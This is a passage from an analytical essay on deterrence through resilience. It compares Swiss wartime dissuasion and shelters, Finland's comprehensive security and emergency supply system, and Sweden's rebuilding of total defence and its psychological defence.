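In 1996 parliament set up the Independent Commission of Experts, under the historian Jean-François Bergier, to investigate Switzerland's dealings with Nazi Germany. Its final report, *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002), notes that military experts, at the time and since, have seen largely "symbolic significance" in the strategy of which the redoubt was part. It also cites a Swiss report of August 1940 that 75 per cent of the troops no longer believed they would be ordered to fight. A German study that October assumed that Switzerland would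 surrender quickly. The commission thought this assumption may well have been wrong, but an invader decides based on what it believes. Farquet's evidence partly conflicts with the German study, since he finds that German officers generally still expected the Swiss to resist.

His main explanation is that Germany had higher priorities. After defeating France, it had little to gain from attacking a small neutral neighbour, and it needed its troops first against Britain and then in the east. Italy also held back, because Mussolini's government preferred a buffer state to a longer border with Germany. It drew up its own invasion plans mainly in case the Germans moved first.

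Farquet's third explanation is the railway through the Alps. Germany supplied Italy with coal through Switzerland, and by 1941 this traffic was more than three times its 1939 level. Swiss leaders repeatedly hinted in 1940 that they would destroy the tunnels if Germany attacked, although they did not complete the demolition scheme until 1942. Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior official in the German foreign ministry, wrote that Switzerland could not seriously resist an attack but would probably blow up the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels.

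This is better evidence for dissuasion than anything about the army's strength, because it shows a German official weighing what an invasion would destroy. Along with preparedness, the German coal trains running through the tunnels protected Switzerland, because they meant Germany gained by leaving the country alone. If the Swiss had closed the line in peacetime, Germany would have treated it as grounds for war.

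Some historians put more weight on Switzerland's wider economic usefulness, especially its banks and freely convertible currency. Emil Puhl, a vice-president of the German central bank, reportedly said in November 1940 that the absence of Swiss currency controls was a reason to leave the country free. Farquet discounts this as a second-hand remark made after the main danger had passed. The German central bank sold no gold to Switzerland between June and October 1940. On 9 August, the two countries signed a trade agreement under which Switzerland lent Germany 124 million francs, but the German army command drafted new invasion plans within days. Switzerland's financial services could still have mattered more later in the war, since the large gold transfers came mainly in 1942 and 1943.

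The Independent Commission of Experts rejected both the picture of a small state that survived only by its power to resist and that of a country of bribable bankers. In its account, Swiss policy combined economic cooperation with Germany, political civility and military readiness. The commission concluded that Switzerland was spared chiefly by the Allies' determined fighting and by good fortune. Swissinfo later wrote that the report had "destroyed" the idea that Swiss defences prevented an invasion, which goes somewhat further than the commission did. According to Swissinfo's *Probe lays bare Swiss wartime role*, Bergier stressed that the commission's task was not to write a general history of the period. Farquet complains that the commission never coherently explained why Germany stayed out.

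He does not rule out that the army had a small effect. If Switzerland had looked as easy to conquer as Denmark, German leaders might have been more tempted. The evidence from 1940 supports little more than that, and it cannot be used to judge the shelter programme, which began more than twenty years later.

The war also showed that a neighbour can get much of what it wants without invading. Germany cut its coal exports to Switzerland from 11 June 1940, and more soldiers in the Alps could not have replaced the coal. In the August agreement, Farquet writes, the Swiss accepted restrictions on trade with Britain and close German supervision of their foreign trade.

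A Swiss farming programme launched in November 1940 doubled the area under cultivation by 1943, from 182,500 to 366,000 hectares. The Independent Commission of Experts found that this largely made up for lost overseas imports and that, with rationing and price controls, the Swiss ate well compared with their neighbours. There is no sign that this deterred Germany. German officials welcomed the extra harvest as a contribution to Europe's food supply.

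### Cuts and rebuilding since the Cold War

The Swiss Federal Council signalled a change of direction in the title of *Schweizerische Sicherheitspolitik im Wandel* ("Swiss security policy in transition", 1990). It then presented a far-reaching restructuring of the army in *Armeeleitbild XXI* (2001). Alexander writes that successive reforms, smaller budgets and a shift towards international crisis management gradually eroded parts of the old system.

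The shelters survived better, partly because the law kept private builders working on them. According to Swissinfo's *Civil protection celebrates half century*, Switzerland was spending half a billion francs a year on shelters in 1984, but the federal government later stopped subsidising their construction. The coverage rate is above 100 per cent but does not measure the shelters' condition. Many of the ventilation systems in small shelters are more than 40 years old, and manufacturers no longer make them.

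*Verteidigungsfähigkeit und Kooperation*, a more recent Swiss Federal Council report on defence capability, dates the latest reorientation of Swiss security policy to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and devotes a chapter to the opportunities and limits of cooperation with other countries. In 1973 the Council had held that neutrality ruled out operational cooperation in peacetime and allowed the army only to study possible cases internally. If a potential invader now expects Switzerland to have foreign help from the first day, it must also expect heavier losses, but relying on partners makes it harder for Switzerland to present itself as neutral.

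The shelter programme is changing too. Swissinfo reports that the Federal Office for Civil Protection has announced it will phase out shelters with up to seven places in favour of larger, mainly public ones. The government has also decided to invest heavily in public shelters more than 40 years old. In late 2024, officials told Voice of America's *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network* that they wanted to remove some exceptions to the building rules. For the rest of civil preparedness, Switzerland is increasingly looking to other countries. In December 2025 Alexander described it as studying NATO's preparedness standards and the Nordic countries' approach to resilience.

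## Keeping supplies and services running: Finnish comprehensive security

Finland, like Switzerland, tries to ensure that an invader would lose more than it gained. Raitasalo (2023), in *Finnish Defense "Left of Bang"*, sums up Finnish military thinking as "even the biggest bear will not eat a porcupine". Alongside the army, Finland has a detailed civilian system for keeping fuel, food, electricity and payments moving in a crisis. Ministries, municipalities and about 1,500 companies agree in advance who does what and practise together. In the decision rule, the army mainly lowers p and raises C, while the civilian system lowers r.

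In Finland, "total defence" means only the part of comprehensive security that uses society's resources to support the military. The Finnish Government's *Security Strategy for Society* (2025) counts preparedness across society, and communication about it, as part of deterrence. But most of the tasks it sets out would be just as useful in a storm or a pandemic.

### Seven functions and 56 tasks

The strategy is the latest in a series that began in 2003. It names seven vital functions that must continue in all situations and divides them into 56 tasks. Each task has a ministry in charge. When several ministries share a task, the first one listed coordinates the work and reports on it.

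| Vital function | Tasks | Coordinating ministries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 3 | Prime Minister's Office | Keeping state leaders informed |
| International and EU activities | 5 | Prime Minister's Office; Foreign Affairs | Keeping foreign trade going |
| Defence capability | 2 | Defence | Military defence |
| Internal security | 16 | Mainly Interior; also Justice, Finance, Social Affairs and Health | Protecting civilians |
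| Economy, infrastructure and security of supply | 20 | Economic Affairs and Employment; Transport and Communications; Environment; Finance; Agriculture and Forestry; Social Affairs and Health | Energy supply |
| Functional capacity of the population and services | 3 | Social Affairs and Health; Education and Culture | Access to healthcare |
| Psychological resilience | 7 | Education and Culture; Social Affairs and Health; all ministries for some tasks | Public communications |

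Under Finland's competent authority principle, whoever does a job in normal times also leads it in a crisis, with everyone else in support, so nobody has to hand over control in the first hours of an attack. If a cyberattack cuts the power and stops the water pumps, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment is in charge of energy supply, the Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry of water, and the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health of hospitals. The drawback is that a hybrid attack on several sectors at once has no obvious lead ministry, and the strategy describes coordination as crucial in such cases.

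The Prime Minister's Office does much of that coordinating. Its Government Situation Centre works around the clock, and ministries and agencies must report serious incidents to it. The Security Committee, a permanent cross-sector body, prepared the strategy and helps ministries fit their plans together in peacetime. In an emergency it can serve as a panel of experts, but the ministries keep their powers.

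Below the national level, Finland's wellbeing services counties run health, social and rescue services. Their contingency plans set out how they will work with municipalities, companies and voluntary organisations. The Emergency Powers Act requires municipalities to make their own plans. Regional readiness committees and preparedness forums share information, and regional authorities help coordinate the plans and hold exercises. The government was still reforming these regional structures when it adopted the strategy.

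Authorities are supposed to manage with their ordinary powers for as long as they can. An armed attack, a very serious accident or a widespread dangerous disease can justify declaring a state of emergency, which gives them additional powers. Under Finlex's *Emergency Preparedness Act* (2011), an English version of the same law, the government can in urgent cases apply these powers immediately by decree for up to three months. The decree lapses if the government does not submit it to parliament within a week.

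The system also depends on people in different sectors knowing one another. The National Defence Courses, which began in 1961, bring politicians, senior officials, company directors, journalists and military officers together for several weeks to study the country's security. Participants then know whom to call in other sectors. Local leaders attend similar regional courses. The strategy lists the national courses among its examples of good practice, along with joint exercises, which also help planners find gaps.

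### The supply agency and its pools

Finland's supply planning goes back to shortages during the First World War, according to a Finnish Parliament document. The National Emergency Supply Agency opened at the start of 1993, just over a year after the Soviet Union broke up. It manages the state's emergency stocks and organises planning with companies, which own most of the country's critical infrastructure.

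The companies plan together in "pools", one for each line of business, such as electricity, liquid fuels, ports, water supply, insurance and the media. Most pools belong to a broader sector, such as energy or food. Slides from AHK Finnland (2025), the German-Finnish chamber of commerce, list 27 pools, about 1,500 companies and about 40 public-sector organisations. The agency also pays for 35 preparedness experts, who work for its contract partners.

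In normal times, a pool surveys the risks in its industry, writes guides and runs exercises. When a disruption begins, its members exchange information and report shortages on a shared platform, and the National Emergency Supply Agency combines the reports into a national picture. Emergency stocks are used only in severe situations. Participation is largely voluntary, although many industries also have legal duties to keep operating. The agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025* describes members as strongly committed and keen for more exercises.

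More than 180 organisations signed up for one of those exercises, on food supply, which began in March 2026 (National Emergency Supply Agency, *TIETO26 exercise strengthens cooperation in case of emergencies*, 2026). In April, nearly a hundred officials and logistics managers practised for a military attack on Finland (National Emergency Supply Agency, 2026).

#### What Finland stores

Finland holds at least five months' worth of fuels. Fuel companies keep part of this in compulsory stocks and the state keeps the rest. The five-month rule exceeds the 90 days that the EU and the International Energy Agency require of their members, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Topical questions and answers about security of supply* (2022). The state also stores enough grain for nine months of normal consumption. It held six months' worth until it bought more after Russia's full-scale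 invasion of Ukraine, according to the agency's *Procurement of additional grain for emergency stockpiles completed* (2023). A separate law requires reserve supplies of medicines.

According to Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness*, the agency publishes these quantities but keeps the warehouse locations secret. This partly solves the signalling problem discussed earlier, because an attacker can learn how long Finland could hold out without learning which sites to bomb first, though it has to trust the published figures.

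Stocks mostly give Finland time to respond. An attacker that stops Finland's fuel imports probably won't win concessions within a month. But more than 80 per cent of Finland's foreign trade crosses the Baltic Sea, and if an enemy closed the sea for a year, five months of fuel would only postpone the shortage. To keep r low, Finland has to find other suppliers or routes before the fuel runs out.

#### Who pays

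The state budget covers the National Emergency Supply Agency's running costs, about €25 million a year. A separate National Emergency Supply Fund pays for stockpiles and other preparations, and its income comes from a fee that consumers pay mainly on electricity. The agency's *Funding* page estimates that the fee will raise €66 million in 2026 and €92 million in 2027. The fund is worth about €2 billion, most of it held in the stockpiles, and it can borrow up to €600 million with the government's permission.

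Until April 2026 the fee fell mainly on fossil fuels, so it raised less money as Finland burned less of them. Adjusted for inflation, annual revenue had almost halved since the early 2000s, according to the National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025). A new law moved the fee to electricity and increased it. The same law turned the National Emergency Supply Agency into an ordinary government agency, according to the agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026).

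In 2025 stockpiling cost €4.53 per resident, excluding capital costs and what companies spend on backup generators, spare parts and staff time. The National Audit Office of Finland found that nobody knows how much companies spend, only that the supply fund could not cover it. Foreign governments that admire the Finnish model should therefore not treat the published figure as the full cost. The auditors also criticised the government for setting supply goals in 2024 without costing them or deciding which should come first. Some agencies had failed to budget for critical work, so the supply fund paid for it, including the salaries of officials at the National Cyber Security Centre.

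### Losing Russian fuel

The loss of Russian energy in 2022 shows how the system works when a supply fails. Before the war, about 70 per cent of the crude oil Finland refined came from Russia, which also supplied gas through a pipeline at Imatra.

The agency began monitoring the crisis in December 2021, two months before the invasion. The pools gathered information from their companies, and the agency turned it into weekly situation reports for the government and industry. The companies then did most of the practical work. Neste, the main refiner, replaced most of its Russian crude with other grades, such as North Sea oil. Some energy companies switched from gas to other fuels.

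Russian gas stopped flowing to Finland in May 2022. Finland could still get gas through Balticconnector, a pipeline from Estonia, and demand was low in summer. For the following winter, it arranged a floating terminal for liquefied gas at the port of Ingå. The agency was ready to supply protected customers, such as households, if Balticconnector failed too. It treated the emergency stocks as a last resort throughout.

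The agency informed the public through a set of questions and answers on its website, published in March and updated until September. It explained how Finland would manage without Russian gas and how large the country's fuel stocks were. It also asked people not to hoard food and advised every household to be able to cope alone for at least three days.

If Russia meant the gas cut as pressure, it gained very little. Finland applied to join NATO that same month and went ahead with its application. But Finland used much less gas than central Europe and had prepared for the cut all spring, so this was a fairly easy test of its resilience.

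In April 2026, during a war in the Middle East, the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finland has no shortage of fuels or grain* (2026) told the public that crude oil was arriving from the North Sea and that the Neste refinery could make far more fuel than the country needed. Prices rose anyway, because oil trades on a world market. Stocks can keep petrol stations open without keeping prices down, so an attacker that only wants to make voters poorer may still partly succeed. Finland also agreed to contribute 1.8 million barrels to an international release of oil, according to the IEA, so its partners drew on its preparations as well.

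The same assessment found that Finland needs better supplies of fertiliser and domestic vegetable protein, better backup for its waterworks, and grocery shops that can stay open during disruptions. In one region, Kymenlaakso, the agency had begun testing ways to keep shops and fuel stations running.

According to the agency's 2025 review, cooperation between companies and authorities led to a fast response to cut sea cables and an early start on repairs. Repair at sea requires a suitable ship, however, and in 2025 Finland and its partners were still planning how to keep one available in the Baltic at short notice. Interviews with 140 critical companies showed that their cyber defence capabilities were at the same level as in 2022, although cybercrime had grown since then.

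### Shelters, reservists and the Kuopio exercise

Finland has about 50,500 civil defence shelters with room for 4.8 million people, or about 85 per cent of the population, according to The Independent's *Inside the vast underground bunkers ready to protect Helsinki from Putin*. The share is lower than Switzerland's, but Helsinki has more shelter places than residents. Many of the large shelters have a peacetime use. The Defense Post's *Finland's Colossal Bomb Shelters a Model for Jittery Europe* (2025) describes an underground swimming hall in the capital that staff can drain and turn into a shelter for 3,800 people within 72 hours.

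A sports hall that people use every week is less likely to fall into disrepair than an empty bunker. But 72 hours to prepare the shelters is enough only if the government sees the attack coming. Missiles can arrive within minutes, and planners have begun to take this more seriously since the war in Ukraine.

On 2 and 3 September 2026 more than 2,000 people practised moving into a shelter in Kuopio, a city in central Finland. The shelter is a cave that normally serves as a sports and events centre and can hold about 7,000. *Shelter 2026 also invites the public to take part* (City of Kuopio, 2026) says the exercise aimed to test the protection of a large population and cooperation between authorities. *Finns who survived Soviet bombings are training the next generation* (Burrows, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a scenario in which cyberattacks had disrupted the city's power and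 water and Russian missiles threatened it. Conscripts in protective suits measured radiation, schoolchildren had their lessons in the cave and hundreds of people slept there.

Burrows calls it Europe's biggest civil defence exercise since the Second World War, but the city says only that it was the largest of its kind in Finland for decades. The 2,000 people who took part were less than a third of the number the cave can hold, and they knew the date in advance. The exercise could show whether the procedures worked, but not how frightened residents would behave.

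Its organiser, the retired colonel Asko Muhonen, said Ukraine had shown that people need shelter close by, even if it could not withstand a nuclear attack, because they sometimes have only minutes to reach it. Burrows points out that shelters are also no use against sabotage. The head of the local electricity company said that heavy snow and storms were still the biggest threat to its network, although cyberattacks had increased significantly since 2022. He also reported unexplained stickers on vulnerable equipment. Finland's security service looked into such sightings and found nothing of concern.

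Kuopio's conscripts are part of a national system in which more than 70 per cent of Finnish men serve for between six months and a year. Raitasalo puts the reserve at almost a million people. The planned wartime strength of the armed forces is about 280,000. Major General Sami Nurmi of the Finnish Defence Command, interviewed by Olech in *We are not at war, but we are certainly not at peace*, describes conscription, the reserve and NATO membership as the foundation of the country's defence.

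Finland is open about its preparations, and a hostile government can follow them in the news. About 800 foreign delegations have visited the Merihaka shelter in Helsinki, according to the Daily Tribune's *Finland's massive bomb shelters draw world to Helsinki in quest for security* (2026), and Finnish companies use it to attract export customers. One visitor to a Kuopio sauna told Burrows that "the best defense of Finland is to make it not worth attacking". This is close to the Swiss idea of dissuasion, and it shows that at least some of the public understands the policy this way.

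### Why Finland kept its system

Most European countries reduced their armies after the Cold War and reorganised them for missions abroad. Finland kept conscription and went on buying tanks, rocket launchers and air defence systems. Raitasalo argues that it did so because Russia was still next door and its military strength was still enormous, even though its intentions might have changed in the 1990s. A government can scrap a military capability in a few years, but he estimates that a full military transformation takes about 30 years, so a country that waits for its neighbour to become hostile again will start much too late.

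The civilian side was kept, but it changed considerably. Raitasalo describes the old, military-focused total defence as slowly decaying during these years. From 1999 officials planned for epidemics, computer failures, terrorism and environmental disasters as well, and in the early 2000s they worked through about 60 threat scenarios. The 2003 strategy brought this planning together. Because the system also handled storms and epidemics, it had work to do every year, which probably made it easier to defend in budget negotiations than a system meant only for an invasion.

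### Can other countries copy it?

Some writers attribute Finland's success to conditions that other governments cannot copy. In *Empowering the Citizen*, a student paper based mainly on official publications, existing research and interviews, Leino (2026) cites the wars against the Soviet Union, high trust in the authorities and the media, and willingness to defend the country, which 80 per cent of Finns expressed in a survey. Leino argues that Estonia's more military approach lacks this depth. Raitasalo likewise credits good schools, the welfare state and conscription with holding society together, and thinks Russian information campaigns have had "practically zero effect" in Finland.

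These accounts are plausible, but they explain one case by listing everything distinctive about it. Neither separates the effects of trust, schools and the supply system. Leino also writes that Estonia withstood a large Russian cyberattack in 2007, so a country can apparently do well without Finland's history. Trust may also be partly a result of the supply system, since companies that have planned together for 20 years and households that have seen shops stay open through a pandemic have some reason to expect the arrangements to work next time.

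Others argue that countries can borrow Finland's institutions. In *Finland's Civil Preparedness*, Dermańska (2026) considers the model hard to replicate in full but useful as a blueprint for Poland and its neighbours. The supply agency urges the rest of Europe to prepare in the same way, in an opinion piece copied on News Sniffer's *Finland is ready for the next crisis* page, though it has an interest in saying so. The agency's own study of six other countries, including Sweden, Germany and Japan, found that Finnish cooperation between companies and the state was exceptional in quality and scope, which suggests that it is hard to reproduce.

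Much of the Finnish system does not depend on national character. Any parliament can put a fee on electricity, buy nine months of grain and name the ministry responsible for water. Switzerland got its shelters through a building law, without going through Finland's wars. The pools are harder to copy, because they depend on competitors telling one another and the state about their weaknesses. A government could make membership compulsory, but the answers would probably be less candid. Conscription is harder still for a country that has abolished it, because it must persuade young people to accept it again. A country that adopts the Finnish model is therefore likely to build up stocks years before it achieves the same cooperation. It may become better at limiting harm well before it has an army that could deter an invader.

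### The Niinistö report and the EU

The European Union has begun to try this. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, asked Sauli Niinistö, who had just stepped down as Finland's president, how Europe could prepare better for crises and war. His report, *Safer Together*, appeared at the end of October. It proposed that households across the EU be able to manage alone for 72 hours, as Finnish authorities already advised, and that about a fifth of the EU budget contribute to security and preparedness.

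Finland had been working towards this for some time. Days before the report came out, the Finnish Government's decision on security of supply goals, *Valtioneuvoston päätös huoltovarmuuden tavoitteista* (2024), called for an EU "preparedness union" based on comprehensive security. Its strategy would cover every policy area and give companies and citizens a role.

The Commission presented a Preparedness Union Strategy in March 2025. It contains 30 actions and adopts the 72-hour target for households. It also introduces "preparedness by design", the principle that officials should consider the effect on preparedness whenever they draw up an EU policy. A separate stockpiling strategy followed in July. These are plans and recommendations, and member states still decide how much grain to store and whether to build shelters. The National Audit Office of Finland expects European funds and joint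 projects to strengthen the country's preparedness, but it warns that EU and NATO membership also bring new obligations whose cost is hard to predict.

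## Preparing the population to keep resisting: Swedish total defence

Sweden dismantled its total defence system after the Cold War, while Finland largely kept its own. Sweden has been rebuilding since 2015, so its experience gives some idea of how long rebuilding takes. Swedish authorities have also surveyed the public since the 1950s on whether the country should resist an attack, which provides rare long-term evidence about the public's will to resist.

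The public's will to resist matters to an attacker because many attacks work only if people give in. If the voters in the blackout case can manage at home for a week, the engineers have a week to restore the power, and r is smaller.

### Dismantling and restart

Sweden was the first country to adopt total defence, in the 1950s, according to the Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *All hands on deck*. Its Cold War system combined conscription, shelters and civil planning with "psychological defence", meant to maintain the population's will to resist. *Försvarsvilja* (2025), a report by today's Psychological Defence Agency, traces psychological defence to a government inquiry that finished in 1953 and led to a permanent board a year later.

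After the Cold War, Swedish governments replaced the defence against invasion with a smaller professional force meant to stop crises from spreading. Policymakers had come to regard total defence as inefficient, according to Uttryck Magazine's *Kristersson's Sweden* (2024). Governments called up fewer conscripts each year and suspended conscription in 2010. Two years later the supreme commander, Sverker Göranson, said that Sweden could hold out alone for a week against an attack on a limited area. Sweden still has about 64,000 shelters, according to bb.lv's *Готовясь к войне, Шведское агентство по чрезвычайным ситуациям поменяло название* (2026), though many need new generators and air filters.

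The government ordered total defence planning to resume in April 2015 and brought back conscription in 2017. Civil defence recovered much more slowly. *Den statliga styrningen av det civila försvarets uppbyggnad* (2025), by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, concludes that the state did not steer the rebuilding effectively enough between 2015 and 2024. Civil defence had no earmarked money until 2018, when it began to receive just over SEK 400 million a year. Larger sums came only with the defence bill for 2021–2025. The auditors think the work started in earnest in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and a reform that grouped agencies into sectors such as energy, transport and food.

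The auditors found that the government's goals were too general for agencies to know what they had to achieve. Until 2022 most agencies concentrated on their own organisations and paid less attention to the companies in their field. The way the armed forces communicated their need for civilian support made planning harder for some agencies. Funding often lasted only one year. Riksrevisionen thinks the government should have given every sector a defined task and funding early on, as it did for food supply.

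Sweden also couldn't simply reuse its old plans, because its economy had changed. Lallerstedt (2021) cites globalisation and deregulation in *Rebuilding Total Defense in a Globalized Deregulated Economy*, and the auditors add digitalisation and new technical dependencies. A private company rarely earns anything from a spare generator it may never use, so it is unlikely to buy one unless the state requires it or pays.

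### What the rebuilding costs and what it has achieved

The Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, adopted the current defence resolution for 2025 to 2030 in December 2024, and civil defence has received substantially more money since then. In June 2025 all the parliamentary parties agreed that the state could also borrow up to SEK 300 billion for defence between 2026 and 2034. Up to 50 billion of this can go to civil infrastructure and stocks of food, medicines and fuel. The government allocated about 11 billion of the civil share in its budget for 2026, according to the Swedish Defence Commission (2026), in which the parliamentary parties prepare defence policy together.

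These sums are large compared with those of 2018 but may still be too small. *Civilt försvar mot 2030* (2022), a report by MSB, then the civil contingencies agency, estimated that a strong enough civil defence would cost up to SEK 27 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, or 135 billion in all. The civil share of the loan would cover about 37 per cent of that. The comparison is rough, because the loan runs for longer and civil defence also receives money from the ordinary budget.

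On 1 January 2026 MSB became the Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency (Myndigheten för civilt försvar), with a clearer mandate to coordinate civil defence across the country. Its director general, Mikael Frisell, says it now plans for war first because a society ready for war can also handle ordinary crises. Finland's planners, by contrast, expanded their system from war to also cover storms and epidemics.

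*Förmågan inom det civila försvaret 2026* (2026), the first assessment by Myndigheten för civilt försvar under its new name, finds progress in every sector. More organisations now plan for war, and some are building up stocks. But it also finds that essential services need better plans for working without outside supplies, much remains to be done to secure enough staff, and authorities need better ways of deciding who gets scarce resources. The agency warns against comparing the results directly with those of earlier assessments, because it had less data this time and NATO membership had raised the requirements.

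The Swedish Defence Commission finds that, outside a few sectors such as health care and food, most of the system lacks concrete supply preparations such as stockpiles and tailored contracts. It also accepts that Sweden cannot protect all its critical infrastructure and must therefore become much better at repairing it. This is the reasoning behind deterrence by resilience, but repair is one of the abilities that the civil defence agency considers too weak.

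The military side also has delays. The commission expects the new Dalarna Regiment in Falun to reach full capacity after 2035, more than 15 years after the Riksdag decided to create it. The commission concludes that a country can't satisfactorily restore its total defence once a crisis has begun, and should therefore maintain it in calmer times too. Sweden's experience in the eleven years since the restart supports this, although a government that provided money and clear orders at the outset could probably move faster.

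Sweden keeps the detailed ratings for each sector secret, but anyone in Moscow can read the published criticism. This openness helps the Riksdag correct mistakes, but in the meantime it gives an attacker reason to estimate r as higher than the Swedish government would like. The attacker may keep using that estimate for some time after Sweden has closed the gaps.

### Total defence duty

Everyone living in Sweden between the ages of 16 and 70 has a legal duty to take part in total defence. Wilton Park, a British government conference centre, describes the three forms of this duty as military service, civilian service and general national service. Under general national service, the state can assign people to ordinary work such as teaching or digging roads. The Psychological Defence Agency notes that nobody over 50 can be called up for military service in war.

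Military conscription is selective. If too few people volunteer, the state conscripts others to fill the remaining places, as hirado.hu's *Ha nincs elég önkéntes, jön a kötelező sorkatonai szolgálat Svédországban* (2026) explains. The government has also revived conscription for civilian work, beginning with the rescue services, for which the civil defence agency wants to train about 2,000 young people a year.

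Civilian duty can also apply to people who already have the necessary skills. To create a reserve for repairing the power grid, the state-owned operator, Svenska kraftnät, looked up licensed electricians aged 18 to 60 in the national register of wartime postings. It excluded those with a military posting and assessed the rest by criteria that included health and where they lived. The manager in charge told Prospect that ten per cent of those selected contested the decision (*This is so big that I can't believe I'm part of it*). A reserve like this directly lowers r by adding trained repair crews whom the operator can call on after an attack.

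The register matters because an electrician cannot repair a substation and serve in an infantry company at the same time. As more organisations reserve staff for wartime, they compete for the same people, and the Swedish Defence Commission has called for clear procedures to settle these conflicts. Nordic Defence Sector's *Civil defence gets new personnel supply system* (2026) reports that the Riksdag has adopted new rules on staffing civil defence, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

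### The brochure and a week at home

In 2018 the Swedish authorities revised a Cold War booklet, *If War Comes*, and sent it to nearly five million households as *If Crisis or War Comes*. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Total Defence for the 21st Century?*, the booklet explains the total defence system and people's duties in it. Households received a new edition in 2024.

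Its best-known passage tells readers that Sweden will never give up if another country attacks it, and that any information that resistance should cease is false. An invader might seize a radio station or imitate the prime minister's voice, which AI tools have made easier. A false order to surrender achieves little if people have already learned to ignore it. The passage also warns a potential attacker that capturing the government might not end the war. The drawback is that a government that wanted a ceasefire would have to convince its own population that the order was genuine.

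Most of the advice is more practical. The authorities ask everyone who can to be ready to manage at home for at least a week, with water, food that keeps without a fridge, warmth, cash and a way to receive information. In March 2026 Sweden's central bank advised each adult to keep about 1,000 kronor in cash, enough for a week's essentials if digital payments fail, according to Banker's *Швеция отпуска 1.4 млрд. крони за запаси от гориво и храна* (2026).

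*The Strategic Environment and Planning Assumptions for Swedish Total Defence, 2025–2030* (2026), issued jointly by the armed forces (Försvarsmakten) and the civil defence agency, assumes a major war in Europe lasting at least three months. Civil organisations should be able to manage on their own resources for at least two weeks of that time. If households can cope for the first week, the authorities are free to help hospitals, care homes and people who could not prepare.

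The minister for civil defence, Carl-Oskar Bohlin, said more bluntly in March that the brochure was meant to keep citizens from becoming an unnecessary burden in a crisis. He added that the government had to do its part too, and announced SEK 1.4 billion for local preparations. The money was to go in roughly equal parts to equipment such as generators, local reserves of essential goods, and secure premises for local leaders.

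In a survey by the polling company Verian for the grocer Ica, reported in Dagens PS's *Hybridkriget ökar*, 67 per cent of Swedes said their food and water at home would not last seven days, rising to 74 per cent in the big cities. A separate survey, Origo Group's *Hemberedskap 2025* (2025), asked which authority makes sure there is food and water in a crisis or war. Only 27 per cent named MSB, the most common answer.

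Ica sells food and gains from such worries, but its survey also suggests that ignorance is not the main obstacle. Fifty-five per cent of respondents had meant to improve their preparations during the past year but had not. The authorities have held a Preparedness Week every year since 2017, so another campaign may achieve less than making it easier to prepare, for example with storage space in blocks of flats. The result for the cities is more worrying, because an attacker who wants to pressure a government is likely to begin with the capital.

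### Would Swedes resist?

Since the 1950s, interviewers have asked Swedes almost the same question, whether Sweden should offer armed resistance if attacked, even if the outcome looks uncertain. With few exceptions, between 70 and 80 per cent have said yes. The share fell from 84 to 66 per cent between 1957 and 1958, and returned to its earlier high in the mid-1990s, during the wars in the former Yugoslavia. In Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar's *Opinioner 2025* (2025), a survey of 1,065 people in November 2025, it was 75 per cent, down from 79 per cent the year before.

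Support for resistance therefore survived the dismantling of the system meant to organise it. It peaked in the 1990s, after the Cold War, and was only about 70 per cent in the years after the restart. The Psychological Defence Agency finds that foreign wars and crises influence the answers, especially when they happen nearby. These figures show little sign that government campaigns influence them.

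CEPA's *Sweden Must Win Its Wars in School* argues that the size of the defence budget doesn't matter if the population is unwilling to fight, and that total defence must rest on shared values. That is true, but on this evidence Sweden in 2015 was short of money, staff and clear orders, while most of its people already supported resistance.

Saying that Sweden should resist is easy, however, and people are more hesitant about their own part in it. The Psychological Defence Agency's report on the will to defend includes these results from the armed forces' survey of 2024:

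| Role | Very or fairly willing |
|---|---|
| Civil defence, without danger to one's life | 84% |
| Civil defence, with danger to one's life | 61% |
| Combat, with danger to one's life | 32% |

In other surveys, the figure for combat ranges from 31 to 60 per cent. When Widmalm, Persson and Thyselius (2025) asked simply whether people would fight for their country, 53 per cent said yes, 13 per cent said no and 34 per cent did not know. The low figure for combat is less alarming than it looks, because many of the respondents are too old to fight and total defence needs far more civilians than soldiers. The middle row of the table matters most for recovery, because it includes the people who would have to repair a power line that the enemy may bomb again.

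RUSI's *Uniting Nationalism and Threat Perception for Total Defence* uses Sweden to argue that people need both attachment to their society and an understanding of the threat to it. But warnings can go too far. In January 2024 Swedish leaders told the public that war could come to Sweden. Newspapers reported that children were frightened, and the supreme commander, Micael Bydén, went on children's television to reassure them, according to the Wilson Center's *In from the Cold*.

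Willingness also depends on which country people would be defending. Widmalm and Persson (2026) find that Swedes strongly support NATO membership but are more willing to defend allies that seem close to them in geography and values. An attacker looking for a weaker target within the alliance might notice this difference.

### Psychological defence and freedom of opinion

Sweden opened the Psychological Defence Agency on 1 January 2022 to identify, analyse and help counter misleading information that hostile foreign powers direct at the country. The agency trains public bodies and companies, holds exercises, supports research and publishes handbooks for journalists and the public. Before elections it teaches people to recognise attempts to influence them. In August 2023 Bohlin and the agency's acting director general, Magnus Hjort, described extensive influence campaigns against Sweden and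 announced a further assignment and more money for the agency, according to the Government of Sweden's *New assignment and increased funding to Psychological Defence Agency* (2023).

Critics can reasonably worry that such an agency will move from exposing foreign lies to deciding what citizens should think. During the Second World War, Sweden's State Information Board monitored the media and examined private letters, telegrams and telephone calls to counter hostile propaganda. Critics accused it of promoting censorship (Finabel, 2025). Ördén's *A Genealogy of Swedish Psychological Defence* treats the problem as a long-standing dilemma for democratic government that has changed form over time.

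According to a presentation by an official, Christensson (2025), the agency's remit covers influence by foreign powers, and its stated purpose includes protecting freedom of opinion. Sweden's constitution also forbids the authorities to censor the press in advance. The agency therefore works mainly through training, analysis and advice.

These limits address the fear of censorship well, but they are weaker against the fear that the state itself will try to sway the public. The Swedish Defence Commission calls strengthening the population's will to defend the country a core task of psychological defence, and this task concerns what Swedes believe, whether or not a foreign power is involved. A pacifist who opposes fighting a hopeless war holds a legitimate opinion but lowers the score in the agency's own survey. Foreign campaigns also exploit real domestic grievances, so officials who expose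 a campaign may seem to be dismissing the people who share those grievances.

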